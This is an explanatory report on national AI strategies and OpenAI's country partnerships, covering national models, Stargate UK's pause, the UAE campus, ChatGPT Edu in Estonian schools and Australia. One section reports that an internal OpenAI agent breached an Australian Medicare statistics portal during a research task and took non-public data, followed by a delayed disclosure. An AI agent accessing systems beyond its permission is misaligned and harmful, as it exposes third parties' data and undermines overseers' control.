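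Kevin Degila, who leads work on AI and data at Benin's digital agency, said Benin uses American and Chinese technology and adds local work. This seems the most realistic course for a small country, because the local work can go into the layers that foreign companies neglect. Mozilla's report gives two examples, neither of which needed a frontier model. A broadcaster in northern New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language under a licence that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. In East Africa, farmers point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a model small enough to work without a signal.

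Paula Ingabire, the Rwandan minister who refuses to trade her country's data for a finished application, wants Rwanda's partnerships to become less necessary over time. A good way for a government to judge a contract, then, is whether local staff can run the system after three years. If the supplier's engineers are still doing everything, the country has only bought a service and still depends on the supplier.

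### What national models have achieved

Switzerland has the most open national model. In September 2025, two of its technical universities and its national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with the training data and code. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Its developers trained it on 15 trillion word fragments in more than 1,000 languages.

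By a common rule of thumb, training a model takes six calculations per parameter for each word fragment it is trained on. For Apertus, that gives about 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations, slightly more than Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10²⁴ for the Chinese model Kimi K2.5. On the chips in the Swiss supercomputer, this would take 5 or 6 million chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the final training run would have cost about $10 million, not counting salaries and earlier experiments.

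The Swiss team that built Apertus could afford as much computing as a leading Chinese company used for Kimi K2.5 a few months later. Yet Apertus roughly matched Meta's models of 2024, while Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch AI's index. The difference must come mostly from skill and method, such as the later training that teaches a model to reason through hard problems. The Swiss team also followed stricter rules about which data it used. A country that wants a competitive model therefore needs experienced researchers, who are scarce and expensive, at least as much as it needs chips.

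India chose a private company, Sarvam, to build a model for its own languages. In 2025 the government gave Sarvam the use of 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for six months, which would cost about $36 million at $2 per chip per hour. Sarvam presented two models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, at the Delhi summit in February 2026. They are India's most serious attempt yet to train its own models from scratch. The project reduced India's dependence on foreign models but not on American hardware, since Nvidia is an American company.

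South Korea's experience shows how hard it is to decide what counts as a national model. In 2025 the government picked five teams to compete for its support, with a budget of 530 billion won (almost $400 million), and planned to eliminate some of them at regular intervals. In January 2026 it dropped Naver, the country's largest internet company, because Naver's model included a component from Alibaba's Qwen. The decision made sense if the aim was to have researchers who can build a whole model, but it was much stricter than necessary if the aim was a model that nobody can take away, since Alibaba could not have recalled a component it had already published.

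The French company Mistral is the closest to an independent commercial supplier. It sells its own models, publishes the weights of many of them, and has the French armed forces as a customer. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, with ASML as the largest investor. That is a large sum for a European start-up, but only about a tenth of what OpenAI is now seeking. Mistral also trains its models on chips from Nvidia, an American company. It gives European governments a supplier outside American and Chinese jurisdiction, but its models are somewhat weaker.

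### Are European rules to blame?

Krishnan complained in Delhi that the European Union's AI Act is bad for entrepreneurs. If he is right, Europe depends on American models partly because of its own rules.

The rules have not stopped people from using AI. Microsoft estimates that well over 40 per cent of working-age people use it in both Ireland and France, which apply the Act, compared with about a third in the United States. France is not a special case, though Ireland may be, because many American technology companies have their European headquarters there.

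Krishnan was talking about people who build AI, so these figures do not settle his point. Europe has few such people, and a small company will find it harder than Google to pay for lawyers and paperwork. But the Act came into force only in August 2024, when American companies were already far ahead, so it cannot explain how the gap arose. Europe's start-ups have also long had less capital than American ones, and its markets are divided by language. The Act may still be making it harder to catch up.

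### A plan B

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and a pioneer of modern AI, argues that countries outside the United States and China need a plan B. A fallback can be worth having even if a government rarely needs it and it is clearly worse than the main system.

Suppose a benefits office would lose $20 million if its AI supplier became unavailable for two months, but only $5 million if it could switch to a weaker model on its own servers. If the chance of such an interruption is 5 per cent a year, the fallback saves $750,000 a year on average. The office should therefore be willing to pay $300,000 a year for a server, a downloaded open-weight model and staff who test the switch every few months, but not $30 million for a model of its own.

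Governments that follow Osborne's advice and build AI into more public services will have more reason to pay for a fallback. If 50 offices of that size could share one, it would save $37.5 million a year, which might justify the cost of a national data centre or a model developed jointly with other countries.

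## What have the countries that signed with OpenAI received?

Countries that signed with OpenAI have so far received mainly ChatGPT accounts, training for teachers and help for start-ups. The large data centres have been slower to arrive. Britain's is on hold, and the first part of the Emirates' has its buildings but is not yet running. There is no good evidence yet that a partnership has increased any country's AI use or economic output.

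The table combines the partnerships listed in OpenAI's January report with its May update on schools (OpenAI, 2026) and later news. OpenAI did not date most of the partnerships on the January list. A dash means neither OpenAI source gives a result.

| Country | Date | Main promises | Binding? | Who pays | Reported results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | May 2025 | One-gigawatt data centre, ChatGPT nationwide | Unclear | Group of companies led by G42 | First two buildings finished, not yet running |
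| United Kingdom | July 2025 | AI in public services, later a data centre | No | Nscale was to build, OpenAI might rent | Data centre on hold since April 2026 |
| Estonia | By January 2026 | ChatGPT Edu in every secondary school | Unclear | Public-private foundation | 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers reached |
| Australia | By January 2026 | A$7 billion campus in Sydney, training for 1.5 million workers | Unclear | NEXTDC is to develop the campus | – |
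| Argentina | By January 2026 | Data centre, modern public services | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Germany | By January 2026 | AI for government agencies through SAP's cloud | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Greece | By January 2026 | AI in schools, start-up programme | Unclear | Unclear | 21 start-ups chosen from 240 applicants |
| Ireland | By January 2026 | Training for small firms and young founders | Unclear | Unclear | – |
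| Italy | By January 2026 | Help for start-ups, AI in universities | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Norway | By January 2026 | Data centre that runs on hydropower | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| South Korea | By January 2026 | Data centres with Samsung and SK, joint research | Unclear | Unclear | Joint research under way |
| Jordan | January 2026 | AI in education | Unclear | Unclear | Over 1 million students have tried an AI assistant |
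| Kazakhstan | January 2026 | ChatGPT Edu for teachers | Unclear | Unclear | 84,000 teachers trained |
| Slovakia | January 2026 | AI in education | Unclear | Unclear | University teachers report saving 5 hours a week |
| Trinidad and Tobago | January 2026 | AI in education | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| India | February 2026 | Data centres with Tata, wider use by firms | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Malta | May 2026 | Free ChatGPT Plus for citizens | Unclear | Unclear | – |
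| Singapore | May 2026 | Teaching tools and workshops | Unclear | Unclear | – |
| Chile | November 2026 | Help for the science ministry and start-ups | No | To be agreed | Work plan still to come |

Most of these results count the people reached and give little information about what they did with the tools. In Kazakhstan, for example, 44,000 active teachers sent 1.5 million prompts in the first month, which is about 34 each, or between one and two per working day. Jordan's million students "engaged" with the assistant, which could mean that many of them asked it one question.

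### Britain's paused data centre

Britain's July 2025 memorandum with OpenAI covered AI in public services, sovereign AI and security research. OpenAI was careful to label its commitments non-binding, as Computer Weekly's *OpenAI ‘pauses’ Stargate UK* points out. That September, during President Trump's state visit, OpenAI announced Stargate UK with Nvidia and the British data-centre company Nscale.

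The announcement was also cautiously worded. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UK* (2025) said the company would "explore offtake" of up to 8,000 chips in the first quarter of 2026, and perhaps 31,000 over time. Offtake means buying what someone else's plant produces, so Nscale would provide the computing power and OpenAI would consider renting it. OpenAI had in mind work that must stay under British jurisdiction, such as critical public services, finance and national security.

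The chips had not arrived by the end of the first quarter of 2026, and on 9 April OpenAI paused the project, blaming regulation and the cost of energy. British industry pays more than four times as much for electricity as industry in the United States, Norway or Sweden, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI pauses Stargate UK* (2026). If a megawatt-hour costs $60 in America and $240 in Britain, the 876,000 megawatt-hours that a 100-megawatt data centre uses in a year would cost about $53 million in America and $210 million in Britain. Building the data centre would cost about $3 billion at the price of the Emirates' project. The extra electricity would cost about 5 per cent of that every year, which is enough to make an investor build in another country.

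But British electricity was already expensive when OpenAI announced the project, and there was already a long wait for a grid connection, which takes three to eight years. Requests for connections had grown from 41 to 125 gigawatts by June 2025, three months before the announcement. Energy costs may have risen further after the war with Iran began in February 2026, but the basic problem was known before then.

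The complaint about regulation concerned copyright. Britain's government had wanted to let AI companies train on copyrighted works unless the owners objected. Musicians, publishers and others opposed this, and in late March the government put off a decision. That left OpenAI unsure what the law would be. But it faces similar uncertainty elsewhere in Europe, so Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, called the regulatory excuse "laughable". He suspected that OpenAI had overstretched itself.

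OpenAI had just raised $122 billion at a valuation of $852 billion, but it was preparing to sell shares to the public, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Pauses Stargate UK Data Center Citing Energy Costs* (2026) describes the pause as part of an effort to rein in the company's spending plans. Bill McCluggage, a former deputy head of information technology for the British government, told Computer Weekly that OpenAI's stated reasons were real but probably not its only ones. He pointed to the coming listing and to doubts about how soon AI would pay off. He also thought OpenAI might be pressing ministers for clearer support.

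McCluggage's explanation seems the most plausible, because OpenAI's finances explain the timing better than the energy and grid problems do. Those problems already existed in September 2025, when OpenAI was keen, so they cannot by themselves explain why it was reluctant seven months later.

The project had made little progress. Computer Weekly found no construction or planning applications for data centres at Cobalt Park near Newcastle, the only site the announcement named. In July, the Guardian reported that OpenAI had apparently never visited a key site before announcing the project. According to *OpenAI never visited its Stargate UK site, Guardian finds* (Stan, 2026), an earlier investigation had found a scaffolding yard where the supercomputer was supposed to go.

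The project was still on hold in September. Microsoft, another Nscale customer, has since withdrawn from Nscale's delayed data centre in Loughton, Essex, where it would have been the main tenant, according to DCD's *Microsoft pulls out of delayed Nscale data center in Loughton, Essex*.

Britons can still use ChatGPT, and more than 20 million do, but the country lacks the computing power that was supposed to keep sensitive work under British law. The government called the pause disappointing but could not make OpenAI proceed, because their memorandum was non-binding.

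Osborne urges governments not to wait, yet OpenAI, his employer, is waiting in Britain until conditions improve. The two positions are compatible, since a country can use AI heavily without hosting a data centre. But a finance minister who delays an expensive contract until prices fall is reasoning much as OpenAI did.

### The Emirates' first 200 megawatts

The United Arab Emirates signed the first agreement under OpenAI for Countries, and it has led to more construction than any of the others. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* set out the terms in May 2025. Abu Dhabi would get a one-gigawatt data centre, with the first 200 megawatts due to start in 2026, and people across the country would get access to ChatGPT. In return, the UAE would invest in Stargate's American data centres.

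The Emirates also agreed to cut their AI ties with China in exchange for Nvidia chips and other American technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The deal therefore required them to choose between American and Chinese suppliers, as Osborne's warning implies.

The 200 megawatts were not running in early December 2026. Nagraj (2026), in *UAE–US AI Campus*, reported on 8 December that the two buildings for them were complete. The site is now entering commissioning, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*, so engineers still have to test the power, cooling and computers before customers can use them. They would have to finish within about three weeks to meet the promised date. Even if they miss it by a few months, the project has moved quickly.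 The buildings were finished 19 months after the project was announced, about as long as Huawei took at Horinger to go from clearing land to opening its first AI building.

G42, the Emirati technology group, leads the consortium that is building and investing in the campus, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The country's national security adviser, a brother of its president, controls G42, so the state is closely involved. The one-gigawatt first phase costs $30 billion. A year of ChatGPT Plus for each of the country's roughly 11 million residents would cost about $2.6 billion at the normal price, so $30 billion would cover more than eleven years. Unlike subscriptions, the data centre can earn money by selling computing power abroad. It is mainly an investment in a new industry, and only partly a way to get residents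 to use AI.

The United Arab Emirates already had the highest share of AI users in the world while its data centre was under construction, so the data centre cannot have caused that. Residents used OpenAI models running on computers elsewhere.

The project has also exposed the country to a danger that Osborne did not mention. In March 2026, Iranian attacks damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. In April, Iran's armed forces published a video naming Stargate UAE as a possible target. The site lies near an air base that hosts American troops.

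The first phase is going ahead with added protection, but the government is rethinking the rest of the planned five-gigawatt campus, according to six people who spoke to Reuters. It would probably spread the data centres around the country, put some of them underground and defend them against drones and missiles. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that it continuously reviews the details. Osborne warned that countries without AI would become weaker. The campus may well make the Emirates stronger in the long run, but for now it is another site they have to defend.

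### ChatGPT in Estonian schools

Estonia spent much less. It bought ChatGPT Edu, a version of the chatbot for schools and universities, and its education ministry has brought it into every secondary school through a public-private foundation called AI Leap. By May 2026 the tool had reached more than 20,000 students and 4,600 teachers. OpenAI said in January that more than 60 per cent of teachers used it every week to plan lessons, mark work and teach.

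Teachers who answered a survey about the programme's first year were mostly positive. *OpenAI 교육 AI 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of a report on education that OpenAI published in November, reports that 794 of 828 teachers had used AI in their work. The 723 who estimated how much time it saved them gave an average of 1.8 hours a week.

These teachers may not be typical. If the survey went to all 4,600 teachers with ChatGPT Edu, fewer than one in five answered, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so. If everyone else saved no time, the average saving would be 17 minutes a week. The true average is presumably between 17 minutes and 1.8 hours, though both figures rely on teachers' guesses about how long the work would have taken without AI.

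A learning app for students did badly, with an average rating of 3.07 out of 5 from 182 people. Its net promoter score, the percentage of people who would warmly recommend it minus the percentage who are unenthusiastic about it, was −27.5. Few people rated it, but a supplier had no reason to publish such a poor result except to be candid.

Schools also differ widely in how they have taken up AI. A participant in AI Leap's student programme visited five upper secondary schools between February and April 2026 and interviewed 22 students and 11 teachers. Õpetajate Leht's *Tehisaru* (2026) reports that the most surprising finding was how much the schools differed. At some of them, people did not even know how to create an account or change a password. The ministry gave every school the same tool, so the price of access cannot explain the differences. OpenAI found a similar gap between firms among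 its business customers.

None of this measures learning, and OpenAI acknowledges in its November report that active accounts, usage and satisfaction are not evidence that students learn more. It advises governments to arrange independent evaluations that a supplier cannot veto. This is good advice, and it goes against OpenAI's interest, since boasting about its user numbers would have been easier. OpenAI, AI Leap, the University of Tartu and Stanford University are studying the effect on more than 20,000 Estonian students and have promised to publish their findings, but there are no results on learning yet.

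The effect will probably depend on how students use ChatGPT. Students who ask for explanations or practice questions may well learn more than those who have it write their essays, and the number of accounts doesn't show which use is more common.

Andreas Schleicher, the OECD's director for education, has reported that students who said they used chatbots for schoolwork scored about 20 points lower in science on PISA, the OECD's international test, than students who did not. He stressed that this does not show cause and effect, and weaker students may simply ask for more help.

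Schools cannot avoid the problem by refusing to sign, either. In a survey of 5,000 teenagers in ten European countries, 79 per cent had used AI for homework, but only 47 per cent said anyone had shown them how. The best argument for Estonia's programme is that its students would use chatbots anyway, and now their teachers at least have training and a shared tool.

Every secondary school in Estonia got ChatGPT Edu, so researchers there have no similar Estonian schools without it to use as a comparison. Comparing heavy users with light users would be misleading, since the schools that use it a lot probably have better-organised teachers. Kazakhstan or Singapore could avoid this problem by drawing lots. If 100 schools want a new tool and 50 of them, chosen at random, get it a year early, the difference between the two groups' exam results after that year is a fair estimate of its effect.

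The Centre for Ethics at the University of Tartu has examined the risks of the programme and its app, and AI Leap publishes an overview. The analysis covers the software, teaching, school culture, data use and the role of technology companies. An independent review this early is unusual, and other countries could copy it at little cost.

### Australia and the Medicare portal

OpenAI's plans for Australia were among its largest. NEXTDC, an Australian data-centre company, would build an A$7 billion campus in Sydney where OpenAI's most advanced models could run on Australian soil. OpenAI would also work with large employers and banks to train more than 1.5 million workers, about a tenth of the workforce, and to reach 1.3 million small businesses.

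On 19 June 2026, Australian time, one of OpenAI's AI agents broke into an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the public health insurance system. It took both public and non-public data. The agent was an internal one without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and the company had asked it to research medical spending. OpenAI's review found no sign that it had reached patients' records or other personal information.

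The delay did as much damage to trust as the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents the government released to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August but did not tell the agency that runs Medicare until 10 September, 83 days after the breach, when it emailed an inbox for security tips from the public. Most of the delay was OpenAI's, but the government was slow too. Agency staff noticed the email the next day, but the prime minister's office and the government's main cyber security officials did not hear about it until nine days after it was sent.

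OpenAI apologised in September for the breach and for its response. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised again to members of parliament in October and described new internal measures to control such agents.

On 10 November the government announced an AI safety regulator that could fine companies for breaking new safety and security rules, refusing independent checks of their models or failing to report incidents quickly. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reported that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident "completely unacceptable" but said its direct effects were minor. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review, including one to consider criminal law reforms, possibly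 including an offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm.

The rules would apply to every company that offers frontier models in Australia. The government plans to legislate them in 2027 and has not said how large the fines would be. It is unclear whether the breach broke any existing law, according to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026). Data-centre approvals have also come under more scrutiny since the incident, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026). Closer scrutiny could slow projects like the one in Sydney.

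OpenAI's partnership did not cause the breach, since the agent reached the portal over the internet and could have done the same in a country without a partnership. The partnership did not help either. A government might expect a partner to call a minister or a security chief, but Australia got an email to a public inbox. A contract can fix this by naming the people the company must call and setting a deadline in hours.

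The episode partly supports Osborne. Avoiding AI does not protect a country from other people's use of it, and its security staff need good tools. Tony Burke, the minister for cyber security, said Australia must be able to use the technology to find weaknesses before others do. But the government is getting its new powers over AI companies from legislation, which any country can pass with or without a partnership.

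### A memorandum for Chile, talks in Canada

Chile signed too recently to have received anything. Its non-binding memorandum of 17 November leaves the details to be settled later. Chile also has its own AI plan, with 177 actions across 14 ministries, as Constantin notes, so OpenAI's part in it is small so far.

Like Chile, Britain began with a non-binding memorandum, and two months later its ministers were celebrating a data centre that nobody had ordered. Chile has made no such announcement, so it has less to lose if OpenAI's priorities change. It could now decide what would count as success, for example by measuring how many days the science ministry needs to process a grant application and setting a target for a year from now.

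Canada is still in talks about data centres, though Osborne has already praised its AI adoption plan as one of the clearer ones among Western governments, Constantin reported.

### Did signing raise use or output?

A fair test would compare each country that signed with a similar one that did not, before and after the signing. If the share of people who use AI rose from 30 to 36 per cent in a country with a partnership, and from 30 to 35 per cent in a similar country without one, the partnership could account for at most one of the six points.

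No such comparison seems to exist, and the available figures on AI use are mixed. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore have the highest shares of AI users in Microsoft's ranking, and both are OpenAI partners. But Singapore joined only in May 2026, when it already ranked second. Spain and France were not on OpenAI's January list, yet both have a larger share of AI users than the United States. South Korea, which was on the list, had the largest rise of any country in the second quarter of 2026. Microsoft had attributed the earlier acceleration in Asia partly to models that handle Asian languages better, which are available regardless of partnership.

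Governments that are keen on AI are more likely to sign. Their countries would probably have pulled ahead anyway, so simply comparing partners with other countries would make OpenAI's deals look more effective than they are.

Most of the deals are also too small to show up in national figures. Estonia's programme reaches about 24,600 students and teachers, or roughly 3 per cent of the country's 850,000 working-age people. If about 79 per cent of them already used AI, like the European teenagers in the survey, the programme could have added at most 5,200 new users. That would raise Estonia's share of AI users by 0.6 percentage points, which is less than many countries gain in a quarter without any programme.

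The effect on output is smaller still. If all 4,600 teachers really save 1.8 hours a week, together they save about as much time as 200 full-time employees work, or 0.03 per cent of the around 700,000 people in work in Estonia. That may be well worth having for the teachers and their students, but it is too small to detect in the national accounts.

The lack of a visible effect does not show that the partnerships have failed. If students learn better, the economy will benefit only after they start work, and a data centre can raise productivity only once it is running. Much of the value of ChatGPT Edu may also come from better use by people who already had a chatbot, which would not be measured by counting users. But without visible effects, Osborne cannot cite his partners as proof of what other countries are missing. British firms have not obviously suffered from the pause of Stargate UK,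 nor French firms from being left off the January list.

Malta could provide a better test, because in May it agreed to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus. A whole population would get the same paid tool at a known time, and researchers could compare Malta with another small Mediterranean economy such as Cyprus.

Any measure of use in Malta would have to be per inhabitant, because use per Plus subscriber, the measure in OpenAI's January report, would probably fall as large numbers of light users joined. Figures on hours worked and sales at Maltese firms would show whether the offer affected the economy.
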